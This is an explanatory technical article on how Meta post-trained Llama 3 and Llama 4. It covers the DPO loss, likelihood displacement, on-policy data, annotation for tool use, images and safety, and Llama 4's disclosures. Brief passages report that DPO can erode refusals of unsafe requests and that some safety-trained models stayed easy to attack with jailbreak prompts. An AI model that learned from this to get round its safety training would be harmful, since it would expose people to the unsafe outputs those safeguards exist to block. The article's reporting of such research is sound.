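Each round of Llama 3's post-training ended with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trained the new SFT model directly on annotators' comparisons.

### From a reward to a loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the same problem that PPO tries to solve. The developer wants the chat model to write responses that score highly, but without drifting far from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The limit on drifting keeps the model close to the kind of responses on which the reward model is accurate. Training should therefore maximize the average of

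s(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

over prompts x and the responses y that the model writes. Here s(x, y) is the reward score of response y to prompt x. The model in training gives that response the probability π(y|x), and the reference model gives it π_ref(y|x). The positive number β sets the penalty for drifting, so a higher β keeps the two models closer together.

This problem has an exact solution:

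π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(s(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

The best model, π*, takes the reference model's probabilities and shifts them toward high-scoring responses. Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for a prompt add up to 1. Computing it would require scoring every possible response, so developers can't use this solution directly. But they can rearrange it to give the score:

s(x, y) = β log [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

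Both responses in a preference pair have the same prompt and so the same Z(x), which cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The ranking loss for reward models depends only on that difference. Putting the new expression into it gives the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ(β(a − b)).

Here a is the log-ratio of the chosen response, log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)], and b is the same quantity for the rejected response. The chat model replaces the reward model here, and its score for a response is β times the log-ratio.

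Meta set β to 0.1. In the late parcel conversation, suppose training has made the two-sentence apology about 7.4 times as likely as it was under the reference model, a log-ratio of +2, and the four-paragraph reply about one-twentieth as likely, a log-ratio of −3. The difference is 5, and multiplying it by β gives 0.5. The sigmoid turns this into a probability of 0.62, and the loss is about 0.47. Before training, both log-ratios were 0 and the loss was 0.69.

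With a β this low, the model has to change a lot to fit a clear preference. For the sigmoid to reach 90 percent, the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses must differ by 22. The change per token can still be small, because Llama 3's responses averaged 284 tokens. The model could reach that difference by making each token of the chosen response about 4 percent more likely and each token of the rejected one about 4 percent less likely.

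### When the chosen response becomes less likely

A weakness of the DPO loss is that it can improve even when the preferred response becomes less likely, because it depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. Log-ratios of −2 and −7 differ by 5, as +2 and −3 do, so they give the same loss of 0.47, even though the good apology has become seven times less likely than before training.

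This often happens in practice. *Unintentional Unalignment* calls the effect likelihood displacement and attributes it to pairs whose two responses the model represents similarly, because lowering the probability of the rejected response then lowers that of the chosen one too. In one experiment, the researchers trained Llama-3-8B on a single prompt to prefer the answer "Sure" to "Yes". The probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to as low as 0.39 on average, and some of the lost probability went to "No" and "Never". In another experiment, on unsafe requests, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate dropped from 74.4 to 33.4 percent.

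Displacement is harmless if the probability moves to equally good responses, such as the same apology in different words, but it can get worse with more training. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarize Reddit posts. Of the chosen responses that became less likely during the first pass through the data, 99.63 percent kept falling in each of the next three passes. The model's win rate against its starting point was 51.8 percent after one pass and 34.7 percent after four. A modified loss that reduced displacement kept the win rate at 51.0 percent. The team used a β of 0.01, which penalizes drift much less than Meta's setting did, so Llama 3 was probably at less risk.

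Meta's remedy was to add a second term to the loss, with a weight of 0.2, that directly rewards the model for giving the chosen response a high probability. It is the SFT loss applied to the chosen half of each pair. Meta took the idea from Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, whose version is

loss = −log σ(β(a − b)) − α log π(chosen) / length,

where α is the weight and length is the number of tokens in the chosen response.

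Pang and colleagues, some of whom worked at Meta, tested the term on grade-school math problems with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat. They generated 30 solutions per problem and paired correct ones with incorrect ones. Ordinary DPO raised the model's accuracy from 55.6 to 61.8 percent, while DPO with the extra term raised it to 73.1 percent using the same pairs. The probability of the correct solutions fell during ordinary DPO but rose with the term. SFT on correct solutions alone reached only 65.2 percent, perhaps because it made the incorrect solutions more likely too.

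This is good evidence for the term in mathematics, where a known answer decides which solution is correct, but weaker evidence for text such as apologies, which has no such answer. Meta's weight of 0.2 was slightly below the range of 0.25 to 2 that Pang and colleagues tried, and Meta published no comparison of results with and without the term.

Meta also doesn't say whether it divided the added term by the response's length. At the start of training, DPO pushes up the chosen response's log-probability with a force of 0.05. For a 284-token response, the added term contributes another 0.0007 with the division, which makes it a gentle correction, though one that doesn't fade as DPO's push does. Without the division it contributes 0.2, four times as much as DPO, and the stage would be closer to SFT.

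Later work has kept using the term. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that training with it beat ordinary DPO in the paper's setting. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) found that chosen responses lost little probability with a similar term, but didn't test training without it. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, however, removing the pairs whose two responses the model represented most similarly protected refusals better than adding the term did. Llama 3's filter on weak preferences could have missed such pairs, because it relied on how different two responses seemed to an annotator rather than how differently the model represented them.

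### Why Meta masked the formatting tokens

Llama 3's chat format uses hidden header tokens to mark who is speaking to whom and hidden termination tokens to mark where a message or turn ends. Meta left these tokens out of the DPO loss for both the preferred and rejected responses. When they were included, models sometimes repeated text at the end of a response or stopped abruptly.

Meta hypothesizes that tokens common to both responses create conflicting training objectives. Both parcel replies end with the same termination token, so DPO pushes the model to make that token more likely after the short apology and less likely after the long reply, even though the annotator had no opinion about it. Making the token less likely after the long reply would, if anything, encourage the model to continue a response that was already too long. If that decrease generalized widely, the model would have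 trouble stopping, while a widespread increase would make it stop too soon.

Ordinary words that appear in both responses can cause the same conflict, but only after the texts diverge. If both responses open with "I'm sorry", those tokens follow identical text and cancel out of the loss. Every response has a termination token, and it nearly always follows different text in each response, so the conflict recurs in nearly every pair.

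The model still has to learn when to stop generating. SFT teaches this, and Meta says the extra likelihood term also helped maintain the desired formatting. That suggests the term still covered the special tokens, but Meta doesn't say so or give any measurements for the masking.

### Why DPO used the newest comparisons

Meta mainly used the latest batches of comparisons for DPO. The responses in these batches came from the best models of the previous rounds, so they were closer to what the model in training would write.

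The reward model also learned from the older batches. It has to score many kinds of responses, and an old comparison between a short apology and an invented refund is still valid. DPO, by contrast, changes the probabilities of the particular responses in its data. If the current model no longer promises refunds, making that promise even less likely has little effect, and the old pairs don't include the model's current mistakes.

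Responses are on-policy if they come from the model being trained or a close predecessor, and off-policy otherwise. Rafailov and colleagues recommended collecting preference pairs from the reference model. If that wasn't possible, they suggested first training the reference model on the chosen responses to bring it closer to the data.

Llama 3's newest comparisons were only approximately on-policy, for several reasons:

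- Each pair came from two different models, which could include the code expert.
- The responses came from the previous round's models, while DPO started from a new SFT model. Meta describes building that model from the pre-trained checkpoint, not from the last round's chat model.
- Meta averaged the weights of models from several experiments at each stage, so even the model that came out of DPO was not exactly the one that any single training run had produced.

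Rejection sampling narrowed the gap between the new model's responses and the ones annotators had compared. Many of the new model's SFT targets came from the previous round's best model, so it had learned to write like a model that probably produced some of the compared responses.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) calls methods only partially online if they collect a batch of data after each model update. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) places training on a range from offline to online, depending on how many training steps pass before the model that writes the responses is updated. Training is fully online when that model is updated after every step. Meta collected new comparisons for Llama 3 in each of six rounds, which put its training much nearer the offline end. This was hard to avoid with human annotation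 because annotators can't compare responses after every training step.

### Experiments with on-policy and off-policy pairs

Pang and colleagues' experiment is some of the clearest evidence for refreshing the data. After one round of training, their model solved 73.1 percent of the math problems. Doubling the number of pairs from the original model raised this to only 74.8 percent, while a second round with pairs from the updated model raised it to 78.0 percent. The third and fourth rounds reached 81.1 and 81.6 percent, so the benefit of fresh pairs shrank as the model improved. However, the experiment used the same prompts throughout, whereas Meta made its prompts harder.

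Other results depend on the model. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models with two rounds of DPO. Each round used pairs either from a fixed public dataset of other models' responses or from the model being trained. An automatic preference model labeled all the pairs. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a language model compares responses with reference answers.

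| Training pairs | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.59 | 8.12 | 5.81 |
| Fixed | 27.73 | 20.77 | 5.97 |
| Own | 34.04 | 13.70 | 4.21 |
| Fixed, then fixed | 27.83 | 23.77 | 6.44 |
| Fixed, then own | 40.57 | 33.28 | 4.92 |
| Own, then fixed | 36.36 | 22.22 | 5.73 |
| Own, then own | 44.52 | 19.16 | 5.55 |

Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through Meta's post-training, gained far more from its own responses than from other models'. Zephyr gained more from other models' responses at first, then from its own. Phi-2, the weakest of the three, got worse when it was trained first on its own. Sun and colleagues explain that a weak model rarely produces good responses, so it first needs varied examples from elsewhere. Once it can write good responses, the quality of the pairs matters more than their variety.

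The effects of response quality and source are hard to separate, but one further test helps. After training Zephyr on the fixed pairs, the researchers trained it on pairs from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which were off-policy but better written. It gained 8.55 points, compared with 3.00 from more of the fixed pairs and 12.51 from pairs of its own responses. Better writing seems to account for part of the advantage that Zephyr's own responses had over the fixed pairs.

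The type of task matters too. Li and Khashabi (2025), in *SIMPLEMIX*, kept the DPO method the same and changed only the source of the pairs. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on-policy pairs beat off-policy ones by 5.72 points on math prompts and 7.02 on coding. On creative writing and personal recommendations, they did worse by 2.85 and 3.29 points. An equal mixture gave the best overall win rate for both models tested:

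| Starting model | Before DPO | Off-policy | On-policy | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3-8B-SFT | 8.52 | 14.23 | 15.17 | 20.64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 24.36 | 27.87 | 27.28 | 29.41 |

All three methods used the same number of pairs. Making the model's own responses more varied with a higher temperature slightly lowered the win rate, so variety alone doesn't explain the result. Li and Khashabi caution that they couldn't search every training setting and that automatic judges have biases.

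These results fit Meta's practice of pairing responses from different models, which added variety to fairly recent data. They also suggest that the best mix may differ between code and general English, which made up most of Llama 3's comparisons. But the off-policy pairs in these studies came from unrelated models, some stronger than the model being trained. Meta's older batches came mostly from Llama 3's own weaker predecessors, so Meta probably lost less by discarding them.

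The quality of the chosen responses may also explain why new batches help. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, found that this quality mattered most. When they always rejected the worst available response and improved the chosen one, the win rate rose from 25.8 to 36.5 percent. When they kept the best chosen response and varied the rejected one, the win rate stayed between 33.6 and 36.5 percent. Replacing 10 percent of the data with on-policy pairs raised the win rate from 34.5 to 39.4 percent when the chosen responses were good, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 percent when they were poor. Replacing 20 percent did no better.

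Llama 3's newest batches came from its best models, so they probably had the best chosen responses as well as the closest match to the model in training. Either advantage would justify using them. The two can conflict, since an excellent response from an expert model or a human editor improves quality but is further from what the model would write. Meta gives only the closer match as its reason and reports no comparison between new and old batches. The studies above can't settle which advantage mattered for Meta, because their labels came from reward models or known answers instead of new human judgments.

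### Why Meta dropped PPO

PPO is the more direct way to get on-policy data, because the current model generates responses throughout training. In its April 2024 announcement of the first Llama 3 models, Meta listed PPO alongside DPO and credited both with the gains in reasoning and coding. Interconnects' *Llama 3*, a commentary on the release, noted that DPO was the only new method since Llama 2.

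PPO had been part of Meta's recipe, but by July Meta said only that it had "explored" the method. It reported that DPO needed less compute than PPO and performed better, especially on tests of instruction-following such as IFEval. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* also says that more complex reinforcement learning algorithms tend to be "less stable and harder to scale".

The July release added the 405-billion-parameter model, which probably made computing requirements more important. At two bytes per parameter, one copy of its weights takes about 810 gigabytes. During training, PPO has to generate text with the model and run a reward model, usually along with another model that estimates future reward. DPO trains on finished responses, and a developer can compute the reference model's probabilities in advance. Llama 3's rejection sampling also generated a great deal of text, but Meta could do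 that before training began.

Meta's claim that DPO performed better is harder to assess because Meta published no scores for PPO and didn't describe the size of the model or the reward model used in the comparison. Rafailov and colleagues had found DPO at least as effective as PPO, but had tested only models of up to 6 billion parameters. Li and Khashabi describe later comparisons as contradictory, partly because studies often changed the algorithm and the source of the data at the same time.

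Meta's comparison may have had the same problem. DPO trained Llama 3 on new human judgments, while PPO would have trained it on scores from the reward model, which Meta had already used to select SFT data through rejection sampling, so PPO may have had less to add. DPO and PPO also have the same ideal solution only if annotators' choices follow the sigmoid formula. Pan and colleagues show that the two methods can otherwise produce very different models.

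Meta doesn't explain how the recipe changed between April and July, or whether the smaller July models still used PPO, since the paper mainly describes the largest model. The result was specific to Llama 3, and Meta returned to online reinforcement learning for Llama 4.

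## Tool use, long documents, images and safety: where the annotation procedure differed

Llama 3's annotators normally judged whole responses and could read everything they needed within a few minutes. This procedure didn't suit tool use, where a response can combine a good search with a bad answer, or long documents, which can take hours to read. Meta also changed it for images, where small factual errors matter more, and for safety, where the right response depends on a detailed policy.

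### Judging one message at a time

When Llama 3 uses a tool, a single turn can contain several messages. The model writes a tool call (such as a search query), a program returns the result, and the model writes another message based on it. Meta trained Llama 3 to use a search engine, a Python interpreter and the mathematics service Wolfram Alpha.

For tool use, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes annotators comparing two model messages that followed the same conversation. They chose the better one or, if both had major problems, edited one of them. The chosen or edited message was added to the conversation, and the model continued. Annotators couldn't rank or edit the tools' results.

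Suppose the customer with the late parcel asks whether a postal strike is causing the delay. In this invented example, the annotator makes two separate judgments:

| Step | Option A | Option B | Annotator's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| First message | Searches for news of a postal strike | Answers from memory that there is no strike | Chooses A |
| Search result | An article reporting that the strike ended on Tuesday | – | None |
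| Second message | "The strike is still going on." | "The strike ended on Tuesday, so your parcel will arrive on Friday." | Edits B to remove the made-up delivery day |

Comparing whole turns would mix judgments about whether the model should search with judgments about how well it reads the results. For example, one turn might search and then misread the article, while another skips the search and guesses correctly. An annotator who preferred the second turn for its correct answer would also teach the model not to search.

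The problem grows with the number of steps. Suppose a turn takes four messages, and the model gets each one right 80 percent of the time, independently of the others. Only 41 percent of turns will be entirely right, but two-thirds of the messages in the remaining turns will be right. If an annotator rejects one of these flawed turns, DPO makes its good messages less likely along with the bad ones.

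Correcting each message also gives later steps a better starting point. Without corrections, the model in the same example would reach its fourth message with no earlier mistakes only 51 percent of the time, whereas it always would if annotators fixed every mistake as it happened. But the model then gets less practice at recovering from its own errors. Meta partly made up for this by collecting annotations for cases where a tool call didn't produce a satisfying answer.

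Editing had a different purpose here than in ordinary conversations, where annotators could improve a response they had already chosen. Thomas Scialom, who led Llama 3's post-training, described a similar rule for code in a July 2024 interview on the Latent Space podcast. When both outputs were very bad, Meta asked the annotator to correct the better one. He called this "teacher critic" and described it as a form of SFT that helps when the model can't produce a good answer itself. This suggests that Meta used at least some edited responses as SFT targets, although the Llama 3 paper doesn't state this.

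### Evidence for smaller and larger units

Meta doesn't report comparing message-level with whole-turn annotation, but later studies have also used smaller units. *Solving the Granularity Mismatch* (2025) calls pairs of whole task attempts a "coarse" signal and adds pairs that branch from the same point in an attempt.

A weakness of Meta's method is that a search query can look sensible but return nothing useful. In *Davinci-Tool*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) judged each step by what happened afterward. They reset a simulated environment to the same point several times, had the model try a different next message each time, and let each attempt run to the end. A program checked whether each attempt succeeded, and they used DPO to train the model only on the messages where a successful attempt and a failed one diverged.

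Training on only 1,150 of these pairs raised the model's scores on three tool-use tests from 85.1 to 88.2, from 60.6 to 62.8 and from 52.8 to 56.2. Most of its improvement had come earlier, from SFT on 30,395 successful attempts. The main results don't include a model trained on whole-turn pairs, so they show that smaller units can work but not that they work better than whole turns. The method is also limited to tasks whose success a program can check, whereas Meta's annotators could judge whether an answer about a strike was clear and faithful to the article.

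People may also agree more easily about a single decision. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025), annotators judged whether a model should call a tool or answer directly, given how much time had passed in the conversation. Their agreement was 0.857, where 1 is perfect. But the researchers discarded 46 percent of the cases because annotators were unsure, and if the score covers only the remaining cases, it overstates agreement.

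Some qualities are visible only across a whole task. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) compares complete attempts on qualities such as planning and recovery from errors. In *RideWay* (2026), people compare full transcripts for efficiency, but only after the researchers remove failed attempts. Message-level labels would be poor at teaching Llama 3 when one search is enough, because each of its searches could be reasonable by itself.

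### Starting with simple tool calls

Before collecting human annotations, Meta taught the model basic tool use with examples that earlier Llama 3 models had generated. The models wrote prompts that needed a tool, generated the calls, ran them and wrote answers from the results. Meta filtered out about 30 percent of the single-step data, which had calls that wouldn't run or other formatting problems. This preparation left annotators with less to edit.

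Annotators started with single-turn tasks, then moved to tool use within longer conversations, and finally to data analysis and tasks that needed several steps, sometimes more than three. Annotators also worked with uploaded files, including spreadsheets, PDFs and code. In Meta's human evaluation, the largest Llama 3 model beat OpenAI's GPT-4o at running code and drawing plots but did worse with uploaded files.

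The model also had to learn when not to use a tool. To teach this, Meta used easy questions from existing mathematics and question-answering datasets, paired with answers that didn't use tools even though tools were available. Known answers were enough, so Meta didn't need a new human comparison for every question.

Meta left out rejection sampling because it saw no gains on its tool benchmarks. It doesn't explain the lack of gains, which could have several causes. Only a small share of the preference data covered reasoning and tools, so the reward model may have been poor at judging tool calls. The model may also have written nearly the same query every time, leaving little to choose from. Benchmarks that check whether a call is correct could also miss an improvement in the final answer's wording.

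### Why people didn't annotate long documents

Meta considered it mostly impractical to have people annotate long-context examples because reading them was tedious and slow. As a rough estimate, someone reading 240 words per minute would need about three minutes for an average example in Llama 3's preference data. The long-context examples in the SFT data averaged 38,136 tokens, or about 25,000 words, which would take an hour and three-quarters to read. An example at Llama 3's limit of 128,000 tokens would take about six hours.

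Meta couldn't simply leave this data out. When it fine-tuned the model only on short examples, the model lost much of the long-context ability it had gained in pre-training. Meta therefore had earlier Llama 3 models generate most of the long-context data, with three methods that avoided having to read a whole document at once:

- **Questions.** Meta split long documents into pieces of 8,000 tokens and had a model write questions and answers about randomly chosen pieces. During training, the new model received the whole document.
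- **Summaries.** A model summarized each piece, then summarized the summaries. Meta also used these summaries to generate questions that required understanding of the whole document.
- **Code.** Meta removed a file that at least five other files in a software project depended on. The model had to identify those files and write the missing code.

These methods make it easy to produce difficult training questions, because the model that writes a question reads only a few pages, while the model in training has to find the answer among hundreds. But an answer that is correct for those few pages may be wrong for the whole document. If a contract gives a deadline on page 10 and changes it on page 200, a question written from page 10 will teach the model the old date.

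Meta got the best balance between short and long tasks when long examples made up 0.1 percent of the SFT data. Based on the averages Meta reports, these examples were long enough to make up about 5 percent of all tokens in the final mix. Most of those tokens were context, not training targets.

Meta used only short examples for DPO and found that this didn't harm long-context performance as long as the SFT model was already good at long-context tasks. Meta suspected this was because DPO took fewer training steps than SFT and so had less opportunity to undo what the model had learned. Consistent with this finding, *SoLoPO* (2025) derives an upper bound on the long-context preference loss that supports training on short contexts while keeping long-context performance.

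A model can keep its long-context ability without learning which long-context answers people prefer. Meta's long-context benchmarks mainly measured whether the model found facts and answered questions correctly, so they wouldn't show whether readers found its summaries of long reports useful. *LongPO* (2025) describes one way to create long-context preference data without annotators. It trains a model to prefer the response it gives when shown a short extract over the one it gives when shown the full document. This assumes that the short-context response is better, which is less likely when the task depends on the whole document.

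### Comparing answers about images

Meta also tested versions of Llama 3 that could understand images, though it didn't release them with the July 2024 models. Annotators compared responses from two models, chosen from a pool of Meta's best recent models that it updated weekly. They rated the responses on a seven-level scale instead of the four levels used for text. Meta doesn't define the seven levels, but if this was the scale it used to compare finished models, it had only three levels of strength in each direction, plus a tie.

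Meta asked annotators to correct inaccuracies in the chosen response because image tasks "have a low tolerance for inaccuracies". For example, if the better of two responses describes a photograph of a parcel well but misreads the delivery date on its label, choosing it would still reward the wrong date. Meta kept these edits optional because requiring them would have meant fewer comparisons.

Earlier research supports editing for this kind of error. In *RLHF-V* (2023), annotators corrected factual errors in image descriptions instead of ranking whole responses. The responses averaged 64.4 words and about 2.65 corrections. Of the errors, 41.2 percent were about objects, 20.3 percent about positions and 16.5 percent about numbers. The researchers argue that corrections are clearer for annotators and separate factual errors from differences in writing style.

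Meta also made preference pairs without having people compare responses. It used a text-only model to insert small but meaningful errors into conversations from the SFT data, such as a changed object or calculation, and treated the original as the chosen response. For the photograph of the parcel, changing the delivery date from May 14 to May 17 would create a reliable pair if the original response gave the correct date.

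Artificial errors may differ from the mistakes an image model makes. Meta therefore also used responses that rejection sampling had generated but not selected. These came from the model itself, but some may have been correct answers that ranked below others, so their "rejected" labels were probably less reliable.

Using a model to judge responses can introduce bias. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined image comparisons based on ratings from OpenAI's GPT-4V. In pairs of similar length, the preferred responses contained 1.48 times as many hedging expressions, such as "appears to be", as the rejected ones. Some hedging is appropriate when a picture is unclear, but the researchers also found that model judges can reward it when the visual content stays the same. Meta's altered dates avoid this bias because the label depends on a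 known change rather than a model's judgment.

The image comparisons also led to changes in training. Meta penalized the square of the image reward model's scores to stop them from drifting, which the usual ranking loss allows. During DPO, it gradually updated the reference model instead of keeping it frozen, and it dropped comparisons that were too far from what the current model would write. Human evaluators consistently preferred the DPO models to the SFT models they started from, but Meta gives no figures.

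### What annotators supplied for safety

Safety training had to reduce both how often the model broke a safety policy, which Meta measured as the violation rate, and how often it refused a harmless request, measured as the false refusal rate. A model that refused everything would have no violations but would be useless.

Vendors supplied most of the safety data, including adversarial prompts meant to draw out harmful responses. One published example is a request for ways to hack voting machines to help a candidate. Meta also collected borderline prompts, which resemble adversarial ones but should get a helpful answer, such as a question about how to steal the spotlight from a friend. Meta used models to generate more adversarial prompts, partly by modifying existing prompts to include new kinds of attack.

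Annotators also wrote responses to safety prompts, following Meta's guidelines. This was a change from Llama 2, for which Meta soon replaced written safety answers with comparisons. It also qualifies Scialom's remark that Llama 3's post-training had almost no human-written answers. Meta may have made an exception for safety because it wanted responses to follow a particular policy and tone, which two sampled responses might both miss.

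Meta again found inconsistencies, as well as errors, in the written answers from its vendors, especially where the safety policy was subtle, and built AI tools to help check the data. Its experiments showed that the quality of safety data mattered more than the quantity. Meta also wrote guidelines for the tone of refusals and used both models and human editors to revise older responses to match.

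### Safety preference pairs

Meta added adversarial and borderline examples to its DPO data. It found that training worked particularly well when the two responses in a pair were "nearly orthogonal in an embedding space". An embedding represents a text as a list of numbers, or vector, and two vectors a and b are orthogonal when their cosine similarity is zero:

cos(a, b) = a · b / (|a| |b|) = 0.

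So the two responses in a pair are very different. For the question about voting machines, one response might refuse and the other give instructions. Meta describes "crafting" these pairs, which suggests that it didn't just take whatever two models produced. It doesn't say who wrote the responses, how many pairs it used, or how much the pairs improved safety.

*Unintentional Unalignment* offers some support for this approach, because removing pairs with very similar responses protected a model's refusals during DPO. But pairs with very different responses can create another problem. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained six models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on 10,000 safety prompts and tested them with prompts designed to get around their safety training. Models trained on pairs of their own responses, with a reward model choosing the best and worst, were the safest.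 Pairing a model's own rejected responses with chosen responses from people or stronger models gave much worse results.

When GPT-4o's responses were the chosen ones, the training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, but the models remained easy to attack. A simple classifier could also distinguish the chosen responses from the rejected ones. The researchers concluded that the models had learned differences in style rather than what made a request unsafe.

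Borderline prompts may have helped Llama 3 avoid a similar shortcut. If every safety prompt is adversarial, the refusal is always the better response, and the model can learn to prefer it every time. The helpful response should be preferred for a borderline prompt, so if a quarter of the pairs are borderline, that rule is right only 75 percent of the time, and the model's preference has to depend on the request. Borderline prompts wouldn't remove other shortcuts, such as preferring one writer's style because it appears in all the chosen responses.

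Meta tested different proportions of adversarial, borderline and ordinary helpfulness examples but didn't publish the proportions it chose. The best mix depended on model size. In SFT, the 8-billion-parameter model needed a larger share of safety data than the 70-billion-parameter model to reach similar safety, and Meta also tailored the DPO mix to each model size.

Safety training in English didn't transfer readily to other languages, so Meta had to collect safety data for each one. Meta also labeled user prompts to train Llama Guard 3, a separate model that detects unsafe content, and found that human labels were slightly better than those from Llama 3, especially for borderline prompts.

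## What the Llama 4 release says about human feedback

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 with a blog post and a model card. The release included two models, Scout and Maverick, and a preview of a much larger one, Behemoth, which Meta was still training. Meta wrote about post-training in both documents but didn't mention anyone comparing two responses.

### The new training sequence

In each round of Llama 3's post-training, Meta ran SFT and then DPO. For Llama 4, Meta added online reinforcement learning between them and made both SFT and DPO "lightweight". It had found that the two could "over-constrain" a model and hurt its accuracy, particularly in reasoning, coding and math. If earlier training has taught a model to solve a problem in only one way, the model rarely produces other solutions during reinforcement learning, so the training has few chances to reinforce a better one.

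To lighten SFT, Meta had Llama models judge the difficulty of its data and removed "more than 50% of our data tagged as easy". The percentage appears to refer to all the SFT data, not just the easy examples, because later in the post Meta gives the cut for its smaller models as 50 percent of the SFT data. For Behemoth, it cut 95 percent.

Meta also selected prompts for reinforcement learning by difficulty. It alternated between training the model and using the updated model to keep only prompts of medium or high difficulty. Meta had also made annotators' prompts harder after each round of Llama 3, but for Llama 4 it used the model to select harder prompts.

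DPO came last, "to handle corner cases related to model response quality". This is the closest Meta comes in the post to discussing preference data. Meta credits the stage with balancing the model's intelligence and conversational abilities, but doesn't say how many pairs it used, who or what picked the better response, or what counted as a corner case. Its account of Behemoth covers SFT and reinforcement learning but doesn't mention DPO.

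Two other details in the post might involve human feedback. Meta tests its models for safety, partly with expert human testers, and uses data from its testing in post-training. It also thanks a long list of partners, including the annotation company Scale AI. Most of the others are chip makers, cloud providers and software companies, and Meta doesn't say what any of them contributed.

### Human data in the model card

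NVIDIA's *llama-4-scout-17b-16e-instruct* (2025), a page for developers who want to run Scout, reproduces Meta's model card. Meta makes four statements there that bear on human feedback:

- For safety training, it combined "human-generated data from our vendors" with synthetic data.
- It used classifiers built from language models to select high-quality prompts and responses.
- It included adversarial and borderline prompts in its safety data and changed the responses to follow guidelines on tone.
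- It ran "annotation" on its production computing systems, along with fine-tuning and evaluation.

The statement about vendors is the clearest evidence that people supplied training data for Llama 4, but it covers only safety, and "human-generated data" could mean prompts, written responses, comparisons or a mixture. Meta made a similar statement in the Llama 3.1 card, so this one doesn't indicate a change.

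The mention of annotation is even harder to interpret, because it comes from a sentence about hardware and could refer to annotation by models. Llama models judged the difficulty of the SFT examples, for instance.

Meta also made Llama 4 more "steerable" and less preachy, according to the card. Meta used annotators' comparisons for steerability in Llama 3 and may have done so again, but the card doesn't describe the method.

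Llama 4's pre-training data included public posts from Facebook and Instagram and people's interactions with Meta AI, the company's assistant. Meta had said that none of the data for the first Llama 3 models came from users of its products. A conversation with an assistant can contain feedback, such as a request for a shorter reply, but Meta lists these conversations only as pre-training data, where nobody labels one response as better than another.

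The card also omits the number of fine-tuning examples, which Meta's cards for Llama 2 and Llama 3 included. It gives a count only for pre-training tokens, about 40 trillion for Scout and 22 trillion for Maverick.

Meta hasn't published a research paper for Llama 4 like those for Llama 2 and Llama 3. The European Open Source AI Index, which rates the openness of AI models, lists "No preprint found" for Llama 4. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* names public datasets, web crawling, licensing and product usage as Meta's sources of training data, but not human annotation.

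*The Llama 4 Herd: Architecture, Training, Evaluation, and Deployment Notes*, which appeared in January 2026, is an independent summary of public material. Readers could easily mistake it for the missing paper because its title is much like that of the Llama 3 paper. The preprint server arXiv removed it for incorrect authorship. It describes the same three stages of post-training as Meta's release post.

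### Three generations compared

The table sets out what Meta has published about preference data for each generation.

| | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of comparisons | 1,418,091 | Not stated; over 10 million "human-annotated examples" for the April 2024 models | Not stated |
| Rating scale | Four levels | Four levels for text, seven for images | Not stated |
| Edited responses | None described for comparisons | Optional, for "a portion" of the data | Not stated |
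| Rounds | 14 weekly batches | Six rounds | Not stated |
| Domain mix | Helpfulness and safety, collected separately | 81.99% general English, 6.93% coding, 5.89% reasoning and tools, 5.19% multilingual | Not stated |
| Reward model | Two, with accuracies of 63.2% and 64.5% | One for text, with no accuracy figure | Not mentioned |
| Source of DPO pairs | No DPO | Mainly the newest human comparisons | Not stated |
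| Quality checks | Entrance tests for annotators and manual review of their work | A review process, with no results | Model-based classifiers for prompts and responses |

By Llama 3, Meta had already stopped reporting the batch sizes, reward model accuracies and entrance tests that it had published for Llama 2.

In the 2024 paper, Meta disclosed more than before about how it used the labels but less about the people who produced them. It added the domain percentages, the number of responses it sampled for each prompt and its DPO settings. Meta published neither kind of information for Llama 4.

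### Did human preferences matter less for Llama 4?

The Llama 4 column could be read to mean that Meta relied less on human preference labels than before, either because it collected fewer labels or because the labels had less influence on the finished model. One could be true without the other. For example, a small set of comparisons can still have a large influence if it is used to train a reward model that then scores millions of responses.

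Meta's silence about human annotation is some evidence of a change. A release post is much shorter than a research paper, so the fair comparison is with Meta's April 2024 announcement of the first Llama 3 models, in which Meta credited some of its biggest gains in quality to careful data selection and repeated checks on annotators' work. Meta also dropped the count of human-annotated examples from the Llama 4 model card.

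Meta may have used many preference labels without mentioning them. It could have kept quiet to avoid helping competitors, or because it wanted to talk about reinforcement learning, which was newer and more interesting to developers. Suppose, with made-up figures, that there was a 90 percent chance Meta would say nothing if it had used few labels, and a 60 percent chance if it had used many. Someone who began with even odds should then think it 60 percent likely that Meta used few. On these figures, the silence is only weak evidence.

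The cuts to SFT data are weak evidence that Meta relied less on human feedback, because SFT data is not preference data. If models wrote most of Llama 4's SFT examples, as they had for Llama 3, Meta mostly removed model-written text and could have kept all its human comparisons. The cuts may still have reduced people's influence indirectly if a reward model trained on human comparisons had selected the SFT responses, but Meta doesn't say whether it used such a model for Llama 4.

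The lighter DPO stage is more relevant because DPO trained Llama 3 directly on annotators' choices. Meta doesn't define "lightweight", which could mean fewer preference pairs, fewer training steps or smaller updates. Any of these would probably reduce the pairs' direct effect on the model.

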